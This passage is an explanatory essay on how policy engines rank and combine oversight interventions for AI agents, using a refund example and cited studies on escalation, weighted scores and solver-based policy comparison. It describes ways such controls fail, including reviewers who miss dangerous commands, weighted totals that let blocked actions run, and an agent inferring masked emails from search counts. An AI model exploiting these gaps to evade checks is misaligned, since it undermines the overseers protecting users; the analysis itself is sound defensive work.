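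If refund reviewers missed fraud as often as the testers missed dangerous commands, escalation would lose about $691 on the average fraudulent request, compared with $200 for modify. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a refund desk, because examining requests is a refund reviewer's main job, while the testers were interrupted during another task and had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But the fall from 17% to 5% should worry any shop that plans to escalate more. Each extra request may make reviewers worse at handling the others, so escalation could become looser as the shop uses it more.

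Reviewers can also remove themselves from later decisions. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Clicking "don't ask again" turns future escalations into allows, but the log of the first escalation looks the same either way.

Who reviews an action also matters. In *MAS-Guard*, the user confirms it. That works for a coding agent, whose user has a reason to protect their own files. But the user of a shop's refund agent may be the customer, who would readily confirm an $800 payment to themselves. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which estimates whether an agent's action can be reversed, has an even looser option. Under its escalation policy, when the system finds no way to reverse an action, it searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent. If it finds one, it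 approves the call without asking. Otherwise it drops the call and asks the user to confirm. A customer who had just typed "yes" in answer to a different question might have approved a refund without knowing it. Kang and colleagues compared task results only for the policy that refuses such calls, so we don't yet know how well the escalation policy works.

The situation can also change while a request waits. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) models escalation as suspending an action until a supervisor allows or refuses it. An allowed action then runs in whatever situation exists at that later moment. Suppose a colleague pays the customer $800 by hand while the refund is in the queue. If the reviewer then approves the request and the engine doesn't check again, the shop pays $1,600 in total. Fernandez proves that escalation is safe from this only if the final check and the action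 happen as one indivisible step. Without that step, (0, 800) understates what escalation can cost.

Escalation can become stricter than a block when no user is available. Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. In an unattended run, Anthropic explains, it ends the process instead. Of two runs with identical settings, one could therefore stop to ask the user while the other is terminated.

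### Different purposes, different rankings

So far, escalate has always been at least as strict as allow. This no longer holds once the shop cares about privacy, because a reviewer has to read the request. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* had built a prototype that sent anything sensitive to Slack, a workplace chat service, for a person to review. This design keeps a person in control of risky actions but copies the most sensitive material into a chat system.

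In the shop's record, escalation adds the reviewer to those who may receive the customer's data. Each purpose then has its own order:

| Purpose | Order from loosest to strictest |
|---|---|
| Limit payments that no person checks | Allow; modify; escalate and block tied |
| Limit payments of any kind | Allow and escalate tied; modify; block |
| Limit who receives the customer's data | Escalate; allow and modify tied; block |

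Escalate ties for strictest in the first row and is the loosest in the last. If the shop cares about all three purposes at once, block is still stricter than everything else and modify is still stricter than allow. But escalate is now incomparable with both allow and modify, so the first comparison in the chain from the refund scores no longer holds. A consistent full ranking could put escalate anywhere below block, so there are three possible rankings instead of two.

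Adding a dimension can never reverse a ranking, but it can make two ranked interventions incomparable. So a vendor who says a scale covers "risk" in general is making a much stronger claim than one who says it covers unattended payments.

Psychiatrists have tried to rank two interventions by experiment. Guidelines tell hospitals to use the least restrictive intervention, but there was no evidence on whether *seclusion* (locking a patient alone in a room) or *mechanical restraint* (strapping the patient to a bed) restricts people less. In *A Randomized Controlled Comparison of Seclusion and Mechanical Restraint in Inpatient Settings*, Bergk and colleagues (2011) studied 102 patients in three German admission units, only 27 of whom they could assign at random, and asked them to rate the experience from 1 to 5. The initial ratings of the two measures did not differ significantly, but a trial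 this small could easily miss a real difference. When Steinert and colleagues (2013) interviewed patients about a year later for *Subjective Distress After Seclusion or Mechanical Restraint*, the patients judged restraint more negatively than seclusion, according to the review *Effects of Seclusion and Restraint in Adult Psychiatry*. This suggests that the ranking may depend on when patients are asked. It may also depend on what is measured. Both studies measured the distress patients reported, and a hospital that cared more about physical injury might rank the measures differently.

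### The case for a single scale

Single scales still have practical advantages, because software has to do something with every action even when the interventions can't be compared. If one check requires a cap and another requires a reviewer, the agent and the customer must wait until the conflict is resolved. A fixed scale resolves it immediately and gives the same result every time. Developers can test the scale in advance, and an auditor can work out from the log why the engine chose an intervention. The alternative might be to let another language model decide each conflict, which would add cost and make the outcome harder to predict.

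*MAS-Guard* shows that a system built around such a scale can work well. Across six benchmarks and three agent models, it reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3% compared with unguarded agents, while meeting its target for performance on harmless tasks. These results are for the whole system, and its safeguards probably account for most of the reduction, but they suggest that a simple rule for combining interventions need not prevent a system from working well.

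A scale also provides a safe default. When a check fails or a rule is missing, the engine can go to the strict end without working out which response suits the case. Fatmi tested this by forcing timeouts and using an emergency stop, and all 200 trials ended in a denial or a deferral. The strict end is usually safe for refunds, emails and deletions, but not for some industrial machines, which need a command in every cycle.

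The strongest argument for a single scale is that it can be correct. Suppose the shop's insurer covers losses only if a person has approved every payment above $100. For compliance with that rule, escalating the $800 refund is stricter than cutting it to $200, because the $200 would be paid without a person's approval, while an escalated refund could not break the rule. The managers can rank modify and escalate without agreeing about the value of customers' time or the accuracy of reviewers, because they have only one purpose and can measure it with a single score.

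Partial orders may also be impractical. An organization that uses all eight fields of the effects record may find that it can rank very few pairs of interventions. A test that nearly always returns "incomparable" is little help to someone who has to approve a policy on a deadline. A scale with a stated purpose and a few exceptions may serve that person better.

### What a single scale cannot support

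A scale built for one purpose shouldn't be used as evidence about another. The insurer's ranking is no reason to think that escalating protects customers' data, or that it loses less money than a cap. Whether it loses less money depends on how often reviewers approve fraudulent requests, which the shop has to measure.

It is also a mistake to do arithmetic with the steps. Many systems number them, for example 1 for allow, 2 for modify, 3 for escalate and 4 for block, but these numbers only record an order. Chang makes the general point that things can be ranked without having a common unit. If one policy escalates every refund and another allows half and blocks half, their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks stricter. If block is renumbered as 10, the order of the steps stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5.5, so the second looks stricter.

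A check can also take priority over another without being stricter. In Claude Code, "defer" overrides "ask", but a team that replaced all its "ask" hooks with "defer" hooks would not necessarily make oversight stricter, because the change might hand the decision from a person to a program.

The riskiest use is to say that a change between modify and escalate tightens or loosens oversight without naming the purpose. If the shop replaces its $200 cap with escalation, it can truthfully tell the insurer that fewer payments go out unchecked, but it can't truthfully tell its finance director that less money is at risk.

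## Combining the interventions that several checks ask for

An $800 refund may have to pass a fraud check, a spending limit and a privacy rule. Each can return a different intervention, but the engine has to produce one response. The usual rule is to apply the most restrictive intervention.

### Why "most restrictive wins" is popular

When the only possible answers are allow and deny, the rule means that any denial stops the action. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, denies an action if any matching rule denies it, and otherwise allows it if at least one rule allows it. On a longer scale, such as the four steps of *MAS-Guard*, the rule selects the strictest step that any check returned. A majority vote would be less safe, because it would approve the $800 refund if two checks allowed it and one blocked it. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional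 Policies* (2026) rejects voting because permissive tools could dilute a restrictive one.

On a total order, taking the strictest answer works like taking the largest of several numbers, so it has three useful properties:

- The result doesn't depend on the order in which the checks run, or on how the engine groups them.
- Running the same check twice changes nothing.
- Adding a check can make the result stricter but never looser.

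Besanson confirmed these properties by computer for every sequence of one to four answers on a five-step scale. These properties let a team run checks in parallel and add a new one without loosening the result. But if no check returns an answer, the result is the mildest step on the scale, so the engine allows the action. *Tether* avoids this by requiring each policy to state a default for actions that no rule matches.

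### The dropped cap

Suppose the spending check caps the refund at $200 and the fraud check escalates it. Modify scores (200, 200) on the unattended and overall maximums, and escalate scores (0, 800). Whichever way the scale ranks them, the engine drops one of the two requirements:

| Scale, from mildest to strictest | Engine returns | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, modify, escalate, block | Escalate | The reviewer may approve $800 |
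| Allow, escalate, modify, block | Modify | The shop pays $200 with no person involved |

Both scales still have all three properties. The engine gives the same answer every time, whatever the order of the checks, but that answer leaves out what one of the checks asked for. This can't happen on a chain, because the strictest intervention does everything the milder ones would do.

Dropping the cap is sometimes correct. If the spending rule limits software to paying $200 without human review, escalating the full $800 satisfies it. If $200 is the most that this order qualifies for, the limit should apply to the reviewer too. The shop has to write down which rule it means, because both produce the same $200 payment when no other check applies. The rest of this section assumes that the limit applies to everyone.

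### The least upper bound

An *upper bound* of two interventions is any intervention at least as strict as both. The *least upper bound*, or *join*, is the mildest of these, meaning every other upper bound is at least as strict.

To satisfy both checks, an intervention must have an unattended maximum of $0 and an overall maximum of at most $200. Allow fails both conditions, modify fails the first, and escalate fails the second. Block is the only one of the four basic interventions left, so it is the least upper bound.

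Now suppose the engine can also *cap and hold*: cut the refund to $200 and keep it waiting until a person decides. This scores (0, 200). Block is still an upper bound, but cap and hold is milder, so it becomes the least upper bound. Its scores are the lower of the two original scores in each position:

(min(200, 0), min(200, 800)) = (0, 200)

An engine without cap and hold has to use block, so an honest customer gets nothing instead of up to $200. Adding it therefore makes the combined result milder without weakening either check.

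Some sets of interventions have no least upper bound. Suppose the shop also cares whether the payment service receives the customer's name, and its engine has two ways to cap and hold a refund, at $100 with the name or at $200 without it. Both are at least as strict as modify and escalate, which send the name. But the first pays less and the second reveals less, so neither is milder. The engine would have to pick one arbitrarily or block the refund. The shop can fix this by adding the missing intervention, which holds $200 with the name attached.

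Whether a join combines restrictions depends on which way the order runs. *Tether* orders policies by permissiveness, so its join of two policies allows an action if *either* policy does. In such an order, the operation that combines restrictions is the *meet*.

### Merging part by part

AgentBound, the framework from Kaul and colleagues, stores limits apart from the verdict, so it can merge them separately. The strictest verdict wins, but the engine also keeps every constraint, every obligation and the record of which policies were involved. For the refund, this gives:

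| Source | Verdict | Constraint | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending check | Permit | At most $200 | None |
| Fraud check | Review | None | Human approval |
| Merged result | Review | At most $200 | Human approval |

The merged result is cap and hold, which nobody had to define in advance. The same rule prevents a later approval from lifting a ban. If the agent has no authority to issue refunds, a reviewer who approves one satisfies the obligation to get approval but doesn't remove the denial.

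Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, prove that merging of this kind produces the least upper bound. They describe a policy by seven parts, including the tools and data an agent may use, its remaining budget *B*, and whether a person must approve (*h* = 1) or not (*h* = 0). To combine two policies, the engine keeps only the tools and data that both allow, takes the smaller budget, and requires approval if either policy does. For budget and approval, with ∨ meaning "or", the rule is:

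(*B*₁, *h*₁) ⊗ (*B*₂, *h*₂) = (min(*B*₁, *B*₂), *h*₁ ∨ *h*₂)

If we treat the refund limit as a budget, (200, 0) and (800, 1) combine to give (200, 1), a $200 limit with approval required. The combined policy is at least as strict as each original because its budget is no larger than either of theirs and it keeps any approval requirement. It is also the mildest such policy, because any policy at least as strict as both must have a budget no larger than either *B*₁ or *B*₂ and must require approval if either original does. The other five parts work the same way.

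In the evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated policy, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks. The proof doesn't guarantee a 100% intervention rate, because it assumes that the engine has the right facts. If someone has labelled a confidential document as public, the engine will merge the rules correctly and still release the document.

A smaller budget for each agent also doesn't guarantee a smaller total. Suppose an agent with $800 left calls two helpers at once, each with its own limit of $800. Each helper may spend the smaller of its own limit and the caller's remaining budget, so together they could spend $1,600. Tripathi and colleagues prevent this by reserving each helper's share from the caller's remaining budget before the helper starts.

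Some requirements can't be met together. If one check caps payment at $200 and another requires payment in full or not at all, only a payment of $0 satisfies both on an $800 claim, so the engine should block the payment and report the conflict. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains* tests for incompatible policies first and rejects the whole chain of tools if it finds any. Obligations can also conflict because of their timing. A rule to remove the customer's name and a rule that the reviewer must match the name to the order are compatible only if the review comes first, and a list of obligations doesn't show that sequence.

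### Restrictions that merge and restrictions that don't

Part-by-part merging needs a way to combine two restrictions of the same kind. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, work out when this is possible. Their system sits between an agent and its tools. The data's owner limits what any agent may do, and a second policy can only tighten that limit for a particular agent.

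| Restriction | Result of combining two |
|---|---|
| Permit, defer or deny | The stricter answer |
| Filters on a query | Only records that pass both filters |
| Caps on the number of records | The lower cap |
| Lists of fields the agent may see | Only fields on both lists |
| Partial masks and pattern masks | No general rule |

Full redaction is stricter than showing a value, but two partial masks may be incomparable, as when one shows the last four digits of a phone number and the other shows the area code. Masks that search for patterns in free text can also interfere with each other. For example, if one rule replaces the name "anna" with a marker before another rule looks for email addresses, the email rule may not recognise anna@shop.example, and the domain stays visible.

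Millstone and colleagues run such masks in a fixed sequence and use replacement text that can't trigger a later mask, which makes the result repeatable. But their proof that an added restriction never gives an agent more applies only to the ordered restrictions, so it doesn't cover a new partial mask.

Even a hidden value can leak through other answers. In one test, an agent couldn't see customers' email addresses but could search by them, so it searched for fragments and read the number of matches. It got two for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh".

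Their system also keeps the cap when it defers a call, because it stores the request after narrowing it. The reviewer can approve or reject the narrowed request but can't rewrite it, so they would see a $200 refund and could not raise it to $800. The released prototype demonstrates only the holding step. It never sends an approved call, and it applies limits on amounts only in artificial tests.

The system keeps the cap because it merges the verdict and the request separately. When it compares policies, it compares the verdicts first and looks at the requests only if the verdicts match, so holding $800 counts as stricter than paying $200. An engine that chose the stricter of those two plans would therefore lose the cap.

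The database must also interpret the combined query correctly. Suppose an agent searches for orders that are "open OR urgent" and a policy adds "AND handled by my team". Without brackets, many databases treat this as "open OR (urgent AND handled by my team)", which returns every team's open orders. In 116 of the main trials run by Millstone and colleagues, the test database failed to process the combined query properly, and in 65 of these it broadened a filter. Leaving out all 116 hardly changed the overall result. With the system in place, the share of trials with a leak or a forbidden effect fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, while the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Completion fell partly because the test concentrated on requests that the policy should restrict.

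### When a modification changes what other checks see

So far, every check has judged the same $800 request. Once the engine changes the request, those judgements may be out of date. Besanson studies this problem in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, using a simulated retail agent that orders stock. One check examines the data behind an order, another enforces a spending cap, and a third enforces budgets for cost and carbon emissions.

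Each check returns one of five responses, from mildest to strictest: admit, substitute, degrade, escalate, block. The first three let some version of the action run, and the last two hold it. Besanson points out that safety depends on this split between executed and held actions, and that the five-step order is only this system's way of choosing one response. Other systems could use a partial order. Swapping substitute and degrade would change some labels but wouldn't release a held action. Ranking degrade above escalate would release some held actions, because if one check returned escalate and another returned degrade, the action would run in reduced form. This is a good reason for an engine with a single scale to rank escalate above modify, but it doesn't show which of the two loses less money.

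**One pass is not enough.** When the data check finds a faulty unit cost, it substitutes a trusted earlier value, which changes the total. In one of the simulated decisions, the figures were:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Order at the faulty cost | 31.06 |
| Spending cap | 35.54 |
| Order at the corrected cost | 40.02 |

If all the checks run once on the original order, the spending check passes 31.06 and the data check returns "substitute". The strictest result is "substitute", so the engine corrects the cost and sends an order for 40.02, which is over the cap. If the spending check runs again after the correction, it escalates the order.

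In one run of 10,164 decisions, the single pass let through 239 orders that broke a limit. Besanson deliberately set the cap between the faulty and corrected values, so the run shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is. If the faulty cost is too high, a single pass can also make the opposite error and hold an order that would have been within the cap once corrected.

**The re-check protocol.** Besanson's solution is to make the changes first and judge the result:

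1. Run the data check. If it substitutes a value, recalculate everything that depends on that value.
2. In the version with weekly budgets, cut the quantity if the corrected order is over budget, and recalculate again.
3. Run every check on the final order, including the data check, and apply the strictest answer.

Across 30 simulated runs, no order that went out under this protocol violated a check.

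For the refund, the engine would cut the request to $200 and then run the fraud check on the smaller amount. If the fraud check escalates every request from a new customer, a person must still review the $200. If it escalates only refunds above $500, the $200 goes out at once, whereas merging the original results would have held it for no reason. Rechecking the smaller amount is safe only if the $200 limit applies to the whole order and not to each request.

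**The order of modifications can change the result.** Two caps give the same result in either order, but many other pairs of modifications don't. Suppose the shop halves refunds on used goods and also caps refunds at $200. An $800 refund on used goods becomes $200 if it is halved and then capped, but $100 if it is capped and then halved.

Besanson used the simulation to test correcting the cost and cutting the quantity in both orders, on a grid of 243 cases. The results differed in 86 of them. In one case, the agent wanted 10 units at a faulty cost of 5 each, the true cost was 10 each, and the budgets were 60 for cost and 10 for carbon. Correcting the cost first reduced the purchase to 5 units, for a total of 50. Checking the budget first left all 10 units in place because they seemed to cost only 50, and the correction then raised the total to 100. The two orders also gave different results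 in 150 of another 200 cases, chosen at random between the grid points.

The sequence is therefore part of the policy, and Besanson recommends recording it and tracking revisions to it. A fixed sequence solves the problem for these two changes, but with three or more, a later change may make an earlier one necessary again.

**What the protocol assumes.** The safety result depends on seven assumptions, each of which could fail for a refund:

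| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A check always gives the same answer to the same input | A language model escalates a refund once and allows it the next time |
| The number of changes is limited | Two checks keep undoing each other's changes |
| Repeating a correction has no further effect | "Take off 10%" turns $800 into $720, then $648 |
| The replacement value passes the data check | The stored price is missing its date or source |
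| The engine recalculates everything that depends on a change | The item price changes but the refund total doesn't |
| Every check judges the final action | The fraud check saw only the $800 request |
| Nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action | A colleague pays the customer by hand |

A wrong replacement value can also pass the data check. The simulated data check stored values it had accepted and reused them as corrections. Some wrong but plausible costs got past it, and in the daily version it reused them about 15 times per run. Trusting a value only after three consistent readings reduced this to 0.2 times per run. Running more checks doesn't help with errors that none of them tests for, and the combined system missed every error of that kind.

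Re-running every check is sometimes unnecessary. If the only change removes the customer's name and no other check reads the name, the first round of answers still holds. But a team that isn't sure what each check reads should run them all again.

Claude Code has a similar procedure for some calls that it denies in auto mode because a hook rewrote them after the review. According to Anthropic, Claude can submit the rewritten call for review. The hook runs again and may still deny the call or send it to the user, but Claude Code ignores any further rewrite. This prevents an endless loop and ensures that the server has reviewed the version that runs. The drawback is that a hook can't make a second correction, even a useful one.

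### The danger of weighted scores

Some teams prefer to score each check's answer, add up the scores and allow the action if the total is high enough. This lets a good result on one check make up for a bad result on another, which is useful for comparing job candidates but dangerous when each check is supposed to be able to stop the action.

Besanson scored the five responses from 1 for admit to 0 for block, in steps of 0.25. Three checks can produce 125 combinations of responses. In 27 of them every check lets the action run, and in the other 98 at least one check escalates or blocks it. Besanson tried 66 sets of weights with four thresholds each, and the worst setting admitted 48 of the 98 combinations that should be held.

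One setting that produces this result puts all the weight on one check and uses a threshold of 0.5, so it ignores the other two. Few teams would choose that on purpose, but a simple average with the same threshold is almost as bad, admitting 45 of the 98. For example, two admits and a block average 0.67, so the action runs despite the block.

Besanson also gives the exact condition under which a blocked action can get through. Let the checks have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, which are never negative and add up to *W*, and let the engine admit an action when its weighted total is at least τ. If one check blocks, it contributes nothing, so the most the others can contribute is *W* minus that check's weight. This is largest when the check with the smallest weight does the blocking. Some blocked combination therefore passes exactly when:

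τ ≤ *W* − min(*w*ᵢ)

With three checks of weight 1, the right-hand side is 2. A threshold of 2.5 stops every blocked action, but a threshold of 2 does not.

The condition covers only blocks, because only a block scores 0. An escalation scores 0.25, so an action with two admits and an escalation totals 2.25. A threshold of 2.1 would stop every blocked action but still let this escalated one run without going to a person. To stop escalated actions as well, the threshold has to be above *W* − 0.75 × min(*w*ᵢ), which is 2.25 here.

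Raising the threshold can instead stop actions that should run. Three "degrade" answers total only 1.5, although every check permits the reduced action. No threshold can admit that combination and also hold the one that totals 2.25. Changing the weights doesn't help either. Admitting three "degrade" answers requires a threshold of at most half of *W*. Holding every escalation would then require each check to have more than two-thirds of the total weight, which is impossible. Using the *lowest* score instead of the sum solves the problem. With a threshold of 0.5, the action runs only if no check escalates or blocks it.

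Weighted scores are still useful for choosing among actions that have passed every check. Tripathi and colleagues use a risk score this way, so a poor estimate can lead the agent to choose a worse permitted action but not a forbidden one. The shop could also use a weighted score to decide which held refunds its reviewers should look at first.

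## Comparing two policies case by case

Once an engine has a fixed way of combining its checks, its policy assigns exactly one intervention to every action the agent might propose. We can then compare two policies one action at a time. Write *A*(*x*) for the intervention that policy *A* assigns to action *x*:

- *B* is *at least as strict* as *A* if *B*(*x*) is at least as strict as *A*(*x*) for every possible action *x*.
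- *B* is *stricter* than *A* if it is at least as strict and *B*(*x*) is stricter than *A*(*x*) for at least one action.
- The two policies are incomparable if neither is at least as strict as the other.

Under this definition, a policy that tightens a million cases and loosens one is not stricter. Security teams have reason to want a definition this demanding, because an attacker who finds the looser case can use it repeatedly.

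Each case has to include both the action and the facts the engine consults. In an example from *Tether*, an agent uploads a status report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory into the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The engine allows the first upload and denies the second. Likewise, for the shop, an $800 refund on an order with no earlier refund is a different case from an $800 refund on an order that has already had one.

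*Tether* orders its policies in this way, using only allow and deny. One policy is below another if, in every state, the second allows every action the first allows. The policy that denies everything is at the bottom, and the policy that allows everything is at the top. A developer can also make one policy *require* another, so an action must pass both. The result can never be looser than the required policy, whatever rules the developer adds later. A team that only needs its new policy to be no looser than a company baseline can require the baseline and skip the comparison.

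### Two sources of incomparability

Policies can be incomparable even when the only interventions are allow and block. Suppose policy *A* allows refunds of up to $200 to anyone, policy *B* allows refunds of up to $500 to established customers only, and both block everything else:

| Request | Policy *A* | Policy *B* |
|---|---|---|
| $150, new customer | Allow | Block |
| $150, established customer | Allow | Allow |
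| $400, new customer | Block | Block |
| $400, established customer | Block | Allow |

*B* is stricter in the first row and looser in the last. We can rank the two interventions in every row, but the order differs between rows.

The other source of incomparability is a case where the two policies' interventions cannot be ranked. For example, two policies are incomparable if they agree on everything except one $800 refund, which the first cuts to $200 and the second escalates.

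The two problems need different remedies. If the shop adopts its insurer's rule, under which escalating is stricter than modifying, the second pair of policies becomes comparable. No choice of ranking makes *A* and *B* comparable, because every consistent full ranking puts block above allow. Some pairs of policies have both problems. Suppose a new policy escalates electronics refunds that the old one cut, and cuts clothing refunds that the old one escalated. Under either full ranking, one change is a tightening and the other is a loosening, so the policies stay incomparable.

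### Proving the answer with a solver

Software can sometimes compare two policies across all possible requests at once, which is impossible by hand. Cedar is an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a toolkit that translates two Cedar policies into logical formulas and passes them to a *solver*, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. The comparison returns one of four results: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable.

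Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) explain in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* that two questions are enough to tell these answers apart. Let *A* and *B* now stand for the formulas that describe the requests each policy allows, with ∧ meaning "and" and ¬ meaning "not". A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one request makes it true.

| Is *A* ∧ ¬*B* satisfiable? | Is *B* ∧ ¬*A* satisfiable? | Result |
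|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | *A* is more permissive |
| No | Yes | *A* is less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

For the two refund policies, the formulas are:

- *A*: amount ≤ 200
- *B*: amount ≤ 500 ∧ established

The first check looks for a refund of at most $200 that *B* does not allow. Such a refund is below *B*'s limit, so the customer must be new. A $150 refund to a new customer is one solution. The second check looks for a refund of more than $200 and at most $500 to an established customer, and $400 is a solution. Both formulas are satisfiable, so the policies are incomparable.

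Now suppose the shop lowers *B*'s limit to $200. No amount is both at most $200 and above $200, so the second check has no solution. The first check still has its solution, so *B* is stricter than *A*.

A "no" from the solver rules out a counterexample among all requests the formulas can describe, including ones no tester thought of, while a "yes" means a real counterexample exists. AWS wrote the translation step in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the formulas match how Cedar evaluates policies.

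AWS also gives an example of a mistake the check catches. In a photo-sharing application, one rule lets users view and comment on photos they own and on public image files. A developer splits the rule into three for readability: owners may see their photos, anyone may see image files, and nobody may see private files. The comparison returns "less permissive" because the ban on private files now stops owners from seeing their own private photos. Applying the exception for private files only to the second rule makes the two versions equivalent.

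Two policies seem less likely to be incomparable when one is a small edit of the other. Vatsa and colleagues had GPT-4 write 47 cloud access policies from loose descriptions of existing policies, then compared each with the original. Most were incomparable. In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) made 546 altered versions of 29 real policies, for instance by removing a condition or replacing a list with a wildcard. Only 32 of these, about 6%, were incomparable with the original. But most of the edits were of kinds that loosen a policy, so a team that tightens some rules while relaxing others would probably find a higher share of incomparable pairs.

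### Checking four interventions

Four interventions give sixteen ordered pairs of old and new intervention. In four of these pairs the intervention stays the same. For each of the other twelve, the solver checks whether any request fits the pair, such as a request that the old policy modifies and the new policy escalates. Five of the twelve are tightenings, five are loosenings, and the two that move between modify and escalate are neither.

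Suppose the shop compares these two policies:

| Request | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount, account flagged for fraud | Block | Block |
| Up to $200, established customer | Allow | Allow |
| Up to $200, new customer | Allow | Escalate |
| Above $200 and up to $500 | Cut to $200 | Cut to $200 |
| Above $500 | Cut to $200 | Escalate |

Two of the twelve questions have solutions. A $150 refund to a new customer moves from allow to escalate, and an $800 refund moves from modify to escalate. The solver proves that no request makes any of the other ten moves. Neither change is a loosening, but the new policy is not stricter overall because the $800 change cannot be ranked as stricter or looser. The new policy is stricter if the shop cares only about payments that no person checks. If the shop instead gives priority to the overall maximum, the $800 change is a loosening and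 the $150 change is a tightening, so the policies remain incomparable.

The four unchanged pairs need a second look, because a label can stay the same while its effect changes. If the new policy cut refunds to $300 instead of $200, the pair would still be "modify to modify". The shop can avoid this by comparing the payment limits directly. With *u* again for the unattended maximum and *t* for the overall maximum, the new policy is at least as strict as the old one if no request satisfies either of these:

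- *u*(new) > *u*(old)
- *t*(new) > *t*(old)

In the example, the first question has no solution, but the $800 refund satisfies the second because its overall maximum rises from $200 to $800. Swapping "old" and "new" in both questions tests the other direction, so four questions settle the comparison. Running the twelve questions is still worthwhile as a way to find out what kind of change was made.

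*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program that sorts policy changes by their pair of old and new results. Each policy has four possible results: permit, deny, not applicable, and excluded by an assumption. Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a result, and merges two diagrams into one with sixteen possible endings, one for each pair. The comparison took two milliseconds on the policy of a working conference-management system.

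Fisler and colleagues chose not to rank any kind of change above another. A change from deny to permit is often dangerous, but some edits are meant to publish information, and for those the concern is a change from permit to deny.

Their university example shows why the list of changes is worth reading. A careless edit gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave listed eight changes, all from "not applicable" to "permit". The edit was meant to add permissions, so the direction of the changes alone would not have revealed the mistake. But four of the eight involved students' final grades, which assistants were not supposed to touch. Brown University's *The impact of adding TAs* turns that expectation into an automatic test, which fails if any changed request involves final grades. The shop could write a similar test that fails if any flagged account moves out of "block".

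A team can also join the two difference formulas with "or" and search for any disagreement. Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, the manual for a later version, does this for two conference policies. The first solution is a reviewer who has a conflict of interest with the paper assigned to them. This shows that the policies differ, but not which policy lets the reviewer read the paper. To find that out, a team has to run the two formulas separately.

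### Duties, and changes outside the policy text

A policy can attach a *duty* to a permission, such as a requirement to delete the data after 30 days. Two policies that permit the same actions are equivalent in a comparison of permissions alone, even if they impose different duties.

May, Gunter and colleagues, in *Strong and Weak Policy Relations*, compare what policies lead to instead of comparing only their yes-or-no decisions. A policy *strongly licenses* an outcome if one of its rules produces exactly that outcome. It *weakly licenses* an outcome if some rule, or series of rules, produces a result that doesn't conflict with it. They illustrate this with two websites that want to collect a visitor's name and two visitors with different preferences:

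| | Permitted uses | How long the site keeps the name |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | Contact, tailoring the page | As long as is usual in the business |
| Site B | Tailoring the page, anonymous analysis | Not kept |
| Alice accepts | Contact, tailoring the page | As long as is usual in the business |
| Bob accepts | Contact, tailoring the page, anonymous analysis | As long as is usual in the business |

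The sites' policies are incomparable, since each permits a use that the other doesn't. Site A strongly licenses Alice's preference because the two match exactly. Site B doesn't license her preference even weakly, because it permits the analysis, which she has not agreed to. Both sites weakly license Bob's preference, because each permits only uses that he accepts, but neither matches it exactly.

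The weak version is useful when two policies use slightly different terms, but somebody must first decide which differences don't matter, and May and colleagues leave that to the people who write each policy. The shop could safely ignore a duty to email a receipt, but if it also ignored the duty to get a manager's approval, escalate would look the same as allow. The method also tries each rule only once, on the assumption that repeating an action brings no further rights. This assumption fails for a $200 cap that applies to each request separately.

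A policy's effect can also change when nobody edits the policy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied an agreement for sharing certificates of origin, the trade documents that state where goods were made. The agreement sorts each certificate's fields into three classes: public facts, commercial quantities, and identities such as the exporter's name. It grants access by class and imposes a duty to remove identities before an AI agent receives the data. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits and evaluated 344,512 requests before and after each one:

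| Kind of edit | Edits | Changed who may do what | Weakened a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a duty | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Reclassifying a field | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All other edits | 71 | 56 | 0 |

The first row shows the gap that May and colleagues describe. All 13 edits weakened a duty, and comparing permissions would have shown no difference.

The six edits in the second row are harder to catch because they moved one of the three identity fields into a less sensitive class without changing the agreement's text. Moving a field into the public class admitted 80 requests that the policy had previously denied. The duty to remove identities still applied, but to two fields instead of three. A checker that examined only changes to the policy text passed all six edits because the text had not changed.

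Lee and Lee designed the edits themselves and ran them on their own model of the agreement, so the results show that such changes are possible but not how common they are. Their point applies to solvers too. A proof that two refund policies are equivalent holds only if both policies label each request the same way. If the policy escalates refunds on "high-value goods" and someone removes laptops from the list of such goods, the solver will compare two identical texts and return "equivalent". The comparison therefore has to include every list, label and threshold that the policy refers to.

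### Counting permitted requests

When two policies are incomparable, neither is looser case by case, even if one permits more requests in total. Eiers and colleagues built a tool, Quacky, that counts the requests a policy permits without listing them one by one.

When one policy permits everything another does and more, counting the permitted requests can show how much more it permits. In December 2021, AWS accidentally gave its own support systems permission to read customers' stored files, as part of an update that added 23 actions. With names limited to 100 characters, the faulty policy permitted about 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ requests. Removing the file-reading action reduced the total by about a fifth, to 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵, while removing a different action instead left the rounded total unchanged. A comparison that reports only which policy is more permissive would not distinguish between the two removals.

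These totals count every possible name within the length limit, whether or not a customer has a file with that name. Eiers and colleagues note that a team can add its known resources as a constraint to get a count for its own organisation.

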